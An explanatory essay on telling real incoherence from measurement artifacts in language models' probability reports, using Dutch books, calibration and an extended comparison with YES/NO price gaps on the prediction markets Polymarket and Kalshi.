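# Telling incoherent beliefs from measurement artifacts in language models' probability reports

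## What a probability report is and what the audit has to decide

A probability report is a number taken from a language model as its probability for a stated event. Automated systems use these numbers to decide which claims to flag and which cases to pass to a human, and forecasters use them to estimate the chances of election results and market moves. Many of these events are logically related, which limits which combinations of probabilities are coherent.

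Suppose a user asks a model how likely a bill is to pass by June and gets 0.62. In a fresh conversation, the user asks how likely the bill is not to pass by June and gets 0.48. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the reports should sum to one, but they sum to 1.10. The complement gap is the reported probability of an event plus that of its complement (the event not happening), minus one. Here it is 0.10.

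Gaps like this are common. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 2,304 requests from a simulation of people influencing one another's opinions. The model's paired reports summed to 1.18 on average. Larger models do better but still give inconsistent reports. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that all fifteen models they tried gave inconsistent forecasts of stock returns, including recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

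The cause of the 0.10 gap is harder to determine. The model may have no single view of the bill's chances, but the gap could also come from the word "not", the method that turned text into a number, chance variation between two runs, or a pair of questions that doesn't cover every outcome. Prediction market prices show the same kind of gap, and much of it comes from trading costs and contract terms rather than from confusion among traders. An audit is the procedure for finding out which explanation holds for a given model.

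### How text becomes a number

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out the next step, in which a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $v$ with score $y_v$,

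$$\Pr(v) = \frac{e^{y_v/\beta}}{\sum_u e^{y_u/\beta}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\beta$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then either draws a token at random from this distribution or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text, and starts again.

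*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) defines each of these probabilities as conditional on all the preceding tokens. Adding "not" to a question can therefore change all the probabilities that follow, and the calculation doesn't use answers from other conversations. Imel and Qi conclude that because separate calls create separate contexts, the laws of probability alone don't require their answers to agree. It is the user who requires agreement, in order to treat both numbers as descriptions of the same bill.

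Softmax also yields only the probability of a next token, which is a different thing from the probability that a bill passes. Getting from one to the other takes a readout, and three are in general use:

- Under the first-token readout, the auditor asks for a yes or a no and takes the probability of "yes" as a share of the two, so that 0.60 on "yes" and 0.37 on "no" gives 0.60/0.97, or 0.62.
- Under the written-number readout, the auditor asks the model to state a probability and uses the number in its reply.
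- Under the frequency readout, the auditor puts the question many times with random sampling switched on and counts, so that 62 yeses in 100 answers gives 0.62.

The probability a model states can differ from the probability that it generates that statement. For example, a model might generate the tokens "0.62" with probability 0.99. Sampled answers vary because decoding is random. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that reading this variation as uncertainty about the world requires assuming that the model generates each answer with a probability equal to its confidence that the answer is correct. People who use sampling to measure confidence usually don't state this assumption.

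### Coherence and the sure loss

A set of probability reports is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. The complement rule follows at once: the reports for an event and for its complement must sum to one. So does the partition rule. A partition is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and the reports for its members must also sum to one. (An event and its complement are simply a partition with two members.)

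A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation can sum to nearly 1 while its probabilities for a larger partition miss 1 by much more. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" summed to 1.05 on average, while its probabilities for the three labels, each from a separate yes/no question, summed to 1.14. Both excesses mostly reflect the same tendency to give single labels too much probability. Jev gave them 0.380 on average, where any coherent set must average one third, and this excess of 0.047 counts once in a pair and three times in a three-way partition.

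Other rules constrain combinations of events. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that GPT-5 obeyed the complement rule almost perfectly but still committed some conjunction fallacies, rating "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone. So a complement gap of zero doesn't establish coherence in general.

The auditor has to ask the questions in separate conversations for the audit to be informative. A model that sees all the candidate answers together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) observes.

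The classic argument for why a gap of 0.10 matters goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who connected probabilities with betting. Each report is treated as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1.00 if the event happens. An opponent sells the model a ticket on the bill passing for 0.62 and a ticket on the bill not passing for 0.48.

| | Bill passes | Bill does not pass |
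|---|---|---|
| Model pays for both tickets | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Model collects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's result | −0.10 | −0.10 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the stated probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same example with 0.51 on each side, where the bettor pays 1.02 for a certain 1.00. If the reports summed to less than one, say 0.90, the opponent would buy both tickets from the model for 0.90 and collect 1.00.

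Prices that break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices obeying the axioms never allow one, according to the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this equivalence makes checking for Dutch books an unusually complete test. If no Dutch book exists against a set of reports, no other check on the same reports can show them to be incoherent. The test also doesn't require knowing what actually happened, so an auditor can run it today on questions about 2036.

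It would be a mistake to take the loss literally, though. Somebody has to place and settle the bets before any money moves. An incoherent bettor can decline to play, and a careless opponent could take the wrong side and hand over a sure gain. Andrews and Sarkar accordingly treat the "profit" against a model as a measure of how far its forecasts are from coherent ones. (How best to scale that measure is a question for the design of the test.)

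The Dutch book also doesn't show where the error comes from. The opponent makes the same 0.10 whether 0.62 is too high, 0.48 is too high, or each is too high by 0.05. A user could make the reports coherent by subtracting 0.05 from each, giving 0.57 and 0.43, but still wouldn't know what caused the gap.

### What coherence leaves out

Coherent reports can be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin. Reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails sum to one, but both are off by 0.1. An opponent who knows the coin is fair will make money on average by betting against those probabilities, but can't guarantee a profit on any one toss.

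Calibration is a different property again. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats it as the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being correct. For event forecasts, this means that of all the events that receive a report of 0.6, 60% happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without giving a single coherent pair. Take twenty bills:

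| | Report for passing | Report for not passing | Sum | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bills | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | any mix of results |
| Ten other bills | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | eight pass, two do not |

Thirty of the forty reports are 0.6. In the top row, one report per bill comes true whatever happens, for a total of ten. Eight more come true in the bottom row, so 18 of the 30 come true, or 60%. Of the ten reports of 0.2, two come true. The forty reports are therefore exactly calibrated, even though every pair is incoherent.

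The gaps in this example cancel on average because exactly one report in each pair comes true, so calibrated reports over complete pairs must average one half. A consistent lean in one direction, like Jev's, therefore also shows up as a calibration error if someone checks the right question form. Li and colleagues make this point and add that calibration averages away scatter from item to item.

In practice, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Across their fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between reports and outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also found a positive correlation, strong for some logical checks and weak for others. Coherence is therefore a useful early signal when outcomes are years away.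 It can't replace checking outcomes once they are known, because a model that answers 0.5 to every question always satisfies the complement rule, even though its answers carry no information.

### Three possible verdicts

According to Matta and colleagues, a coherence violation by itself refutes the joint hypothesis that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the measurement reflects them faithfully. Either part could be false. The audit is meant to determine which, and it has three possible verdicts.

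An elicitation artifact is a violation that is caused by the question, readout, decoding, noise or prompt and disappears when the auditor removes the cause. Irrelevant text in the prompt can produce one. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, the incoherence of the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose, and some other irrelevant notes had a larger effect. Readouts matter at least as much. Li and colleagues put the same 480 pairs of questions to Qwen3.8-27B under two readouts. The first-token reports summed to 0.74 on average and the written numbers to 1.05, so the errors ran in opposite directions. They conclude that the incoherence is "partly a property of the readout". The user can fix an artifact by changing the method, without replacing the model.

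Persistent inconsistency is a violation that remains after repeats and across equivalent wordings under a given readout. Imel and Qi provide a fairly clear example. They built 24 small worlds with exactly two outcomes each (a token is red or it is blue) and asked three small models for written numbers. The complement gap was two to ten times larger than the change from a paraphrase. Averaging 80 repeated answers per request, on six of the worlds, left most of the gap. For Llama-3.2-3B with the evidence in view, the gap between averages was 0.168, against 0.184 for individual answers. However, with the evidence in view, roughly three quarters of the Qwen and Llama pairs across all 24 worlds were exactly consistent, so a verdict of persistent inconsistency applies to particular questions and a particular readout. A user who reaches this verdict should stop combining answers across question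 forms. Reports from one fixed form may still be useful if they prove accurate when checked against outcomes.

Belief incoherence is the strongest verdict. It requires a persistent inconsistency that appears across readouts and in how the model uses its probabilities, such as which bets it accepts or which actions it selects. Changing the method will not fix such an inconsistency, and the user has reason to distrust the model's judgment on the subject. Most of the evidence so far is not enough to support this verdict. Imel and Qi say that more evidence would be needed to interpret their numbers as internal beliefs, and Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. What would count as a belief in a language model is also disputed.

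### Who needs the answer

When a user applies a threshold to a model's probabilities, the wording of the question can change the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 55 and averts a loss of 100 if a bill passes, so acting is worthwhile when the probability of passage is above 0.55. A user who asks whether the bill will pass gets 0.62 and acts, while one who asks whether it will fail gets 0.48, infers 0.52 for passage, and does nothing. In the first-token reports that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3.8-27B, a cutoff of 0.5 on each question would reject both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

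The problem can get worse when reports are combined. If a system asks one yes/no question per option and treats the results as a distribution, the total probability will be too high, by 0.14 in Jev's case. Imel and Qi ran simulations in which each agent's report feeds into the next round. They started pairs of populations in mirror-image states, and after five rounds the pairs were no longer mirror images for any of the three models.

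For people who train models, the verdict affects what the training would fix. Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a training penalty, which is attractive because it needs no labels. But if the gap is mostly an artifact of one readout, the penalty might only make the model's reports more coherent under that readout. Work by Paleka and colleagues gives some reason to worry about such narrow fixes. They built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers toward consistency on chosen checks, without retraining the model. It improved on those checks but not on others, and it did not become more accurate.

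The auditor checks the mundane explanations before considering whether the model's beliefs are incoherent. The auditor confirms that the two questions are complements, compares readouts and decoding settings, repeats the questions to measure noise, and then varies the wording and the surrounding prompt. If a gap remains, the auditor checks whether it appears across readouts and in the model's choices.

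## Why complementary prices in prediction markets do not sum to one

On the prediction markets Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a US exchange, a YES contract pays $1.00 if an event happens and a NO contract pays $1.00 if it doesn't. One of each therefore always pays $1.00, but their prices often add up to something else, as a language model's 0.62 and 0.48 for the bill do. Researchers have traced most of the gaps in market prices to specific causes.

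Polymarket's rules make it hard for a gap between one and the sum of the two prices to last. Anyone can pay 1.00 to receive a YES and a NO contract on the same event (a split), or return such a pair for 1.00 (a merge), without waiting for the event. If a pair really sold for 0.97, traders could buy it, merge it and keep 0.03 within seconds. So when the two published prices don't sum to one, the reason is usually which number somebody recorded as "the price".

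### The order book and the spread

An order book lists the open offers to buy and sell a contract. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. Suppose the YES contract on the bill has a bid of 0.58 and an ask of 0.61.

The YES bid of 0.58 and ask of 0.61 also determine the NO prices. A buyer offering 0.58 for YES and a buyer offering 0.42 for NO together put up 1.00, enough to create a pair of contracts and give each buyer one. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* describes this kind of match. The YES bid therefore works as an offer to sell NO at 0.42, and the YES ask works as a bid of 0.39 for NO.

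| | Bid | Midpoint | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.58 | 0.595 | 0.61 |
| NO | 0.39 | 0.405 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

If YES has bid $b$ and ask $a$, then NO has bid $1-a$ and ask $1-b$. The two asks sum to $1+(a-b)$, the two bids sum to $1-(a-b)$, and the midpoints sum to one. In a dataset of ask prices, every event will look overpriced by the spread, $a-b$, even if all the traders agree on the event's probability.

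Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom gave the classic explanation of the spread in 1985. Some traders know more than the dealer who quotes the prices. The dealer loses to them on average and has to earn the money back from everyone else. Suppose the dealer thinks the bill has a 0.50 chance, 3% of traders already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. When somebody asks to buy YES, the chance that the bill passes becomes

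$$\frac{0.50 \times (0.03 + 0.97/2)}{0.50} = 0.515$$

where the denominator is the overall chance that the next trader is a buyer. When somebody asks to sell, the chance becomes 0.485. A dealer who sells at 0.515 and buys at 0.485 breaks even. This dealer has a single, coherent belief of 0.50, but the asks for YES and NO sum to 1.03.

Spreads of that size are common. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured spreads on 600 Polymarket events. For prices between 0.40 and 0.60, the median spread was 4% of the midpoint, or about 0.02 on a contract priced at 0.50. For prices below 0.10, it was about 18% of the midpoint, or less than 0.01 on a contract priced at 0.05. Contracts on unlikely events therefore have wider spreads relative to their price but narrower spreads in probability.

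It is less clear that informed traders cause Polymarket's spreads. Dubach split the spread that traders actually paid into a part due to informed trading and a part due to other costs of dealing. Each part had a median of about zero across 97 heavily traded markets. Estimates for individual markets varied a lot, and some were negative, so noise could be hiding a real effect.

### Stale quotes

Prices from different times can also fail to sum to one. Suppose somebody pays 0.61 in the morning for a YES contract on whether a bill will pass. At noon a key senator comes out against the bill, and YES and NO are now each worth about 0.50. Somebody buys NO at 0.50, and nobody trades YES for the rest of the day. The last two trades sum to 1.11, but nobody could have traded at both prices at once, and a YES and a NO together were worth 1.00 both before and after the news.

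Complementary prices are especially likely not to sum to one in thinly traded markets. Polymarket displays the midpoint of the bid and ask, or the last traded price if the spread is wider than $0.10. A wide spread usually means that few people are trading, so the last trade may be old.

Stale prices can get into research data even when the market is up to date. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, collected over 75 million snapshots of order books from 173 basketball games. Their software stored a book only when it changed, and otherwise carried the last known prices forward. Updates for the two sides of a market arrived 2 to 50 milliseconds apart, so the data could pair a new price with an old one and show an arbitrage (a riskless profit) that didn't exist. They fixed this by treating updates within half a second of each other as simultaneous.

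That left 37 apparent episodes in which a trader could profit from the two sides of a single market. Thirty of them came after the game ended, when market makers had withdrawn and only abandoned orders remained. The median spread by then was 75% of the price, compared with 4% before the game. Cheng and colleagues kept the other seven episodes, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds.

There is some reason to doubt even those seven. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) rebuilt Polymarket's YES and NO books from 308,416,666 messages sent during one week in May 2026. They compared every entry with its counterpart on the other side and found that the books mirrored each other exactly, except for 20 isolated inconsistencies that each affected a single pair of entries. They attribute these inconsistencies to the data feed.

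If the books are exact mirrors, the two asks can sum to less than one only when the YES bid is above the YES ask, and the exchange's software would already have matched those two orders. The check covers a later period than the basketball data, so it can't show what the seven episodes were. But it suggests that a gap between YES and NO on the same Polymarket event is almost always a recording problem.

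### Fees, price steps and the no-arbitrage band

Mirrored books force the midpoints to sum to one only when both contracts belong to the same market. When two platforms list the same event, or when each of an event's several outcomes has its own market, the contracts trade in separate books and their prices can sum to more or less than one. Trading costs determine how far the sum can move from one before anyone has a reason to correct the prices.

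Take a YES contract in one book and the matching NO contract in another, with midpoints $m_Y$ and $m_N$. Let $h_Y$ and $h_N$ be half the spread in each book, and let $F$ be the total fees. A trader who buys both contracts pays $m_Y + m_N + h_Y + h_N + F$ and collects 1.00, so buying is profitable only if

$$m_Y + m_N < 1 - (h_Y + h_N + F).$$

A trader who sells both contracts receives $m_Y + m_N - h_Y - h_N - F$ and owes 1.00, so selling is profitable only if

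$$m_Y + m_N > 1 + (h_Y + h_N + F).$$

Between these two limits, neither trade makes money. This range is the no-arbitrage band:

$$1-\delta \le m_Y + m_N \le 1+\delta, \qquad \delta = h_Y + h_N + F.$$

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses a band of the same form, but its $\delta$ also includes blockchain transaction costs and how far a large order moves the price against the trader.

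Polymarket charges a fee of $C \times r \times p \times (1-p)$ for $C$ contracts at price $p$, where the rate $r$ depends on the topic. Only takers, traders whose orders execute immediately against an order already in the book, pay it. In May 2026, Polymarket listed rates of 0.04 for politics, 0.03 for sports and 0.07 for crypto, and charged nothing on geopolitics. It announced further changes for November 20, 2026. At the politics rate, the fee on one contract priced at 0.50 is 0.01.

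In an election with three candidates priced at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, each with a spread of 0.02, the half-spreads add up to 0.03 and the fees add up to 0.04 × (0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16), or about 0.025. So $\delta$ is about 0.055, and the midpoints could sum to anything from 0.945 to 1.055 without offering a profit to someone who trades immediately. With more candidates the band widens, mostly because of the spreads, because the total fee is $r(1-\sum p^2)$ when the prices sum to one and so cannot exceed $r$.

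The right value of $F$ depends on the date. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that Polymarket introduced fees on crypto markets in January 2026, on sports in February and on other categories in March. Applying the 2026 rates to the 2024 election would make gaps that were profitable to trade look unprofitable.

Price steps have a similar effect. An exchange lets traders quote only in fixed increments, which in the 2024 election were $0.01 on Kalshi and $0.001 on Polymarket. Suppose ten minor candidates each have a 0.002 chance of winning. With steps of 0.01, nobody can offer a contract on any of them for less than 0.01, so the ten asks sum to at least 0.10 even if traders make no mistakes. The candidates' combined chance is only 0.02, so the excess is at least 0.08.

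### Capital lock-up

Some gaps persist because traders would have to tie up money until the market pays out. Suppose a trader can buy a YES contract on every candidate for a total of 0.98, fees included, and the market pays out in six months. The trader is certain to receive 1.00, a return of 2.04% over half a year, or about 4.1% a year compounded. A trader who can earn more than that elsewhere has no reason to buy, so the sum can stay at 0.98.

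At a constant 4.1% a year, the size of the gap depends only on how long the money is tied up:

| Time until payment | Price of a certain 1.00 |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.999 |
| Six months | 0.98 |
| Two years | 0.92 |

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates how much the wait for payment lowers prices on Polymarket. It models each price as the probability of the event multiplied by a discount that depends on the length of the wait. One example is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The NO contract traded at around $0.96 for months, so a buyer would earn about 4.2% if he did not. Few of those traders can have believed that the Second Coming had a 4% chance.

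To measure the discount, they looked for contracts that stayed at 0.90 or above for at least seven days and never reversed sharply. They then took the highest prices at each distance from settlement, reasoning that these reflected the least doubt about the outcome. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". Prices of near-certain contracts were further below actual outcomes when settlement was further away, and adjusting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that trend. Even the highest prices probably still reflect some doubt, so these returns are likely overestimates.

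YES and NO prices in the same market still sum to one despite lock-up, because traders can merge a pair for 1.00 at any time. If lock-up lowers the price of NO to 0.96, YES has to trade at about 0.04, which is too high as a probability. Lock-up moves the sum away from one only in a set of contracts that traders can't turn back into cash before settlement.

Paying interest on the locked money should shrink the discount. Kalshi pays interest on balances, and near-certain contracts there trade closer to 1.00 than on Polymarket. This fits the explanation, but the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules.

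### Missing conversion routes

Whether traders have to wait depends on which contract exchanges the platform allows. Gebele and colleagues studied a case where Polymarket allows an exchange in one direction but not the other.

Consider an event with three possible outcomes, A, B and C. A NO contract on A together with a NO contract on B pays the same as 1.00 in cash plus a YES contract on C, whoever wins:

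| Winner | NO on A + NO on B | 1.00 in cash + YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The same holds for any partition $Q$. For a subset $S$ containing $|S|$ of the outcomes,

$$\sum_{k \in S} N_k = (|S|-1) + \sum_{j \in Q \setminus S} Y_j$$

where $N_k$ is the payoff of NO on outcome $k$ and $Y_j$ is the payoff of YES on outcome $j$. To derive this, replace each $N_k$ with $1-Y_k$ and use the fact that all the YES contracts together pay exactly 1. If $S$ contains every one of $n$ outcomes, the formula says that a full set of NO contracts pays $n-1$. If $S$ is empty, it says that a full set of YES contracts pays 1.

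Since November 2023, a Polymarket program called the NegRisk Adapter has let traders exchange the left side of this equation for the right side. Suppose NO on A costs 0.70, NO on B costs 0.75, and somebody is bidding 0.50 for YES on C. A trader can buy the two NO contracts for 1.45, convert them into 1.00 and a YES on C, and sell the YES for 0.50. The trader receives 1.50 within seconds, a profit of 0.05 before fees.

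The adapter doesn't work in reverse. If YES contracts on A, B and C cost 0.27, 0.22 and 0.48, a full set costs 0.97 and is certain to pay 1.00. But no program exchanges the set for cash, so the trader has to hold it until the event is over.

Gebele and colleagues rebuilt the order books for sampled hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026. After every update, they calculated the best profit available in each direction, given the amounts on offer and after fees. They counted each unbroken stretch of positive profit as one episode. They found 2,098 episodes on the YES side, which has no conversion route, and 36 on the NO side, which has one.

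Both counts come from the same platform over the same weeks, so news and the general level of trading can't easily explain the difference. A sample of 51 events from Polymarket's early years provides a rough comparison. Conversion wasn't possible in either direction then, and violations were about equally common on both sides. Polymarket also used a different trading system at the time, so Gebele and colleagues don't treat this as a before-and-after experiment.

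The evidence on duration is weaker. Of the 624 episodes in the duration analysis, 366 were open at both the start and the end of the sampled hour, so their true length is unknown. Among the rest, the median duration was 16 seconds on the YES side and 8 seconds on the NO side, but the NO side had only five episodes.

Realized profits also appear to have come mainly from conversions. Across their samples, Gebele and colleagues attribute about $1.086 million to trades that used the adapter and $32,283 to full sets that traders assembled and held. They excluded 75 conversions by three accounts that made $381,748 in seven minutes, because they looked like transfers between related accounts. The typical profit per conversion fell from about $1 in early and mid-2024 to about $0.08 by early 2026, which suggests growing competition.

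Polymarket's lack of a reverse conversion is a design choice. Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype that, for large events, needs only slightly more computation than the existing conversion. Adopting it would require Polymarket to fix the list of possible outcomes in advance. On Hyperliquid, another blockchain exchange, traders can already do the reverse conversion by combining several operations. Kalshi releases collateral that a trader's combined positions no longer require, but it doesn't give the trader new contracts to sell.

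### Why two estimates of arbitrage profit differ so much

Gebele and colleagues find $291,424 in arbitrage profit in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), who count different things in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate about $39.6 million for the same platform and period, roughly 136 times as much.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
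|---|---|---|
| YES and NO in the same market | Included | Excluded |
| Longest time between purchases | 950 blocks, which they put at about an hour | About ten seconds before a conversion, or ten minutes for a full set |
| Sets with unlikely outcomes missing | Included, with an estimated price for the missing part | Excluded |
| Evidence of arbitrage | One account's trades add up to a profit | A recorded conversion, or a complete set |

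Trades between YES and NO in the same market make up $10.6 million of the larger figure. Gebele and colleagues exclude these trades because the YES and NO order books mirror each other. Nearly all of the rest, about $29 million, comes from events with several outcomes and is still about a hundred times the smaller estimate. Neither study shows how much each definition contributes to this remaining difference.

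The time window probably matters a lot. Suppose a trader buys YES at 0.55, and twenty minutes later, when YES has risen to 0.60, buys NO at 0.40. The pair cost 0.95, so the longer window counts it as an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But the YES and NO prices summed to 1.00 at both times, and the trader profited by taking the risk of holding YES while its price rose. If YES had fallen to 0.50 instead, the pair would have cost 1.05, and the total for pairs bought below 1.00 would not include that loss.

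Saguillo and colleagues also counted how often arbitrage opportunities existed, separately from the profits traders made. They averaged the trades in each block and carried a price forward for up to 5,000 blocks, or about two and a half hours. If a contract didn't trade for longer than that, they set its price to zero. Taken literally, this rule gives a sum of 0.55 when YES trades at 0.55 and NO hasn't traded within that limit. The rule may help explain why all the opportunities they found within a single market had sums below one, typically by tens of cents. Order books, unlike trade records, show what somebody could have bought at a given moment.

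The smaller estimate is the better guide to how inconsistent Polymarket's prices were at any one time, because the larger one also counts successful bets on price movements. The smaller estimate probably misses some real arbitrage, such as trades by people who took an hour to assemble a set or deliberately skipped a candidate with almost no chance.

### Contracts that only look complementary

Two contracts may also fail to cover every outcome exactly once. Their prices then don't have to sum to one, even if the trader is coherent and has no costs.

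Gebele and Matthes compared over 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% were related to an event on another platform, either because both described the same outcome or because one implied the other. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% away from agreement after accounting for trading costs.

Some of the matched markets have subtly different rules. Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York City uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures. Both the matching software and a human checker got this pair wrong.

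The 2024 presidential election had a subtler version of the problem. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on the television networks calling the race for him, and Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. A trader who held YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi faced four possible results:

| Networks call it for Trump | Trump takes office | YES on Polymarket | NO on Kalshi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
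| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair's fair price is one plus the probability of the second row minus the probability of the fourth. If those probabilities were 0.02 and 0.005, the pair would be worth 1.015. Gebele and Matthes treat the pair as a guaranteed payoff of at least 1.00, although they acknowledge that a candidate could conceivably lose the networks' call and still take office.

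Before election night, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi differed by about $0.03 on average after trading costs, and by up to $0.07 for sustained periods. Differences in the platforms' rules can explain part of that gap. So can having money tied up, since Kalshi's contract didn't pay until January and a trader can't cancel a Polymarket position against a Kalshi one. Gebele and Matthes argue that such obstacles, rather than disagreement about the event, keep prices apart. But the platforms also had partly separate groups of traders, who may have had different opinions.

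Some cross-platform price gaps look like real opportunities for profit. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always bought the matched pair with the highest annual return and held it until it paid out. The account gained about 1,219% after costs, over 800 days and 15 trades. This result assumes that the trader could legally use every platform, that every match was correct, and that enough contracts were available at the listed prices.

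### Which gaps are real mispricing

A gap between the sum of the prices and one is real mispricing if a trader could buy or sell the whole set of contracts at the same moment, in a worthwhile quantity, and still make money after fees and a normal return for waiting until the contracts pay out. The contracts' actual rules must also guarantee the payoff.

The 36 episodes on Polymarket's NO side largely meet this standard because traders could convert the contracts immediately. The 2,098 on the YES side are harder to classify because Gebele and colleagues subtracted fees but not the cost of waiting for settlement. A full set priced at 0.98 is clearly mispriced the day before settlement. With six months to go, the same price offers about the return that traders seem to demand for locking up money, so the set isn't clearly mispriced.

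A basketball team that wins by two or more points also wins the game, so if a trader buys "team A wins" in one market and "team A does not win by two or more" in another, at least one of the contracts will pay 1.00. Cheng and colleagues found 290 episodes in which such a pair cost less than 1.00, mostly near the end of games. The median return was about 1%. In 77% of the episodes, there weren't enough contracts on offer to invest even $100. With a limit of $100 per episode, the month's total profit was $559.59.

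Real mispricing can also persist when everyone can see it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why. Professional traders mostly use other people's money, and their investors judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund buys a set for 0.95 that will pay 1.00 next year, and next month the set falls to 0.90. The opportunity is now better, but the fund shows a loss, and its investors may withdraw their money and force it to sell. Knowing this, the fund buys less to begin with. Cheng and colleagues see a similar limit in basketball markets, where the shortage of contracts on offer caps the profit.

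The causes leave different traces in the data, so a researcher can test for them separately:

| Cause | Signature | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Asks sum to more than one and bids to less, by the same amount | Use midpoints from the same moment |
| Stale quotes | The gap appears after news or in thin markets, in either direction | Compare both order books at the same timestamp |
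| Fees | The sum stays inside a band around one | Subtract the fees in force on that date |
| Price steps | The excess grows with the number of very unlikely outcomes | Compare the excess with the smallest allowed price step |
| Capital lock-up | A full set costs less than its payoff, and the gap shrinks as settlement approaches | Convert the gap into an annual return and compare it with other returns |
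| Missing conversion route | Violations concentrate in the direction that traders can't convert | Count violations separately in each direction |
| Different contract terms | The gap lasts even with heavy trading and low costs | List every possible outcome and add up what the contracts pay |
| Real mispricing | A profit remains after all of these checks | Calculate the profit from the prices and quantities on offer at one moment |

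## What the market comparison explains about language models, and where it fails

Researchers already use parts of the market comparison to study language models. Andrews and Sarkar treat a model's probability reports as prices, and Paleka and colleagues treat them as quotes from a market maker. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) treats two ways of asking the same question as two markets for the same contract, and compares a lower and an upper probability to a bid and an ask. The bid-ask comparison comes from the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 theory of interval probabilities.

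The other matches below are analogies. They are useful because each one suggests a test.

| Market cause | Counterpart in a model | Test | Who draws the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | A range of answers instead of one number | Look for a coherent probability that fits inside all the ranges | Dragonevskiy, from Walley's theory |
| Separate venues | Separate readouts or question formats | Compare reports for the same event across readouts | Dragonevskiy for formats; analogy for readouts |
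| Price steps | Rounded answers | Compare the gap with the most that rounding could produce | Analogy, though Andrews and Sarkar calculate the limit |
| Stale quotes | Answers from separate sessions | Hold the model version and its information fixed, then ask both questions together | Analogy |
| Different contract terms | Questions that are not true complements | List every outcome and check that exactly one question comes true in each | Analogy, though Paleka and colleagues run such a check |
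| Conversion route | A step that reconciles the answers | Measure the gap with and without the step | Paleka and colleagues for arbitrage between answers; analogy for the conversion |

### How closely the causes match

Contract terms are the closest match, because the problem is in the wording of the questions, whoever answers them. Paleka and colleagues had a second model read each pair of questions and reject it if one wasn't a true negation of the other. One of their examples is a forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the presidency, which is incoherent because only one party can win. Reports of 45% each would be coherent, since a third candidate could win.

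The market comparison is much weaker for stale quotes. A stale price was set before some relevant news, but a model with fixed weights and no search tool receives no news between sessions. A model's earlier answer can go stale only if the provider updates the model or a search returns new pages, and an auditor can rule out both by recording the model version and the retrieved text. If neither has happened, only prompts and chance can make two sessions differ.

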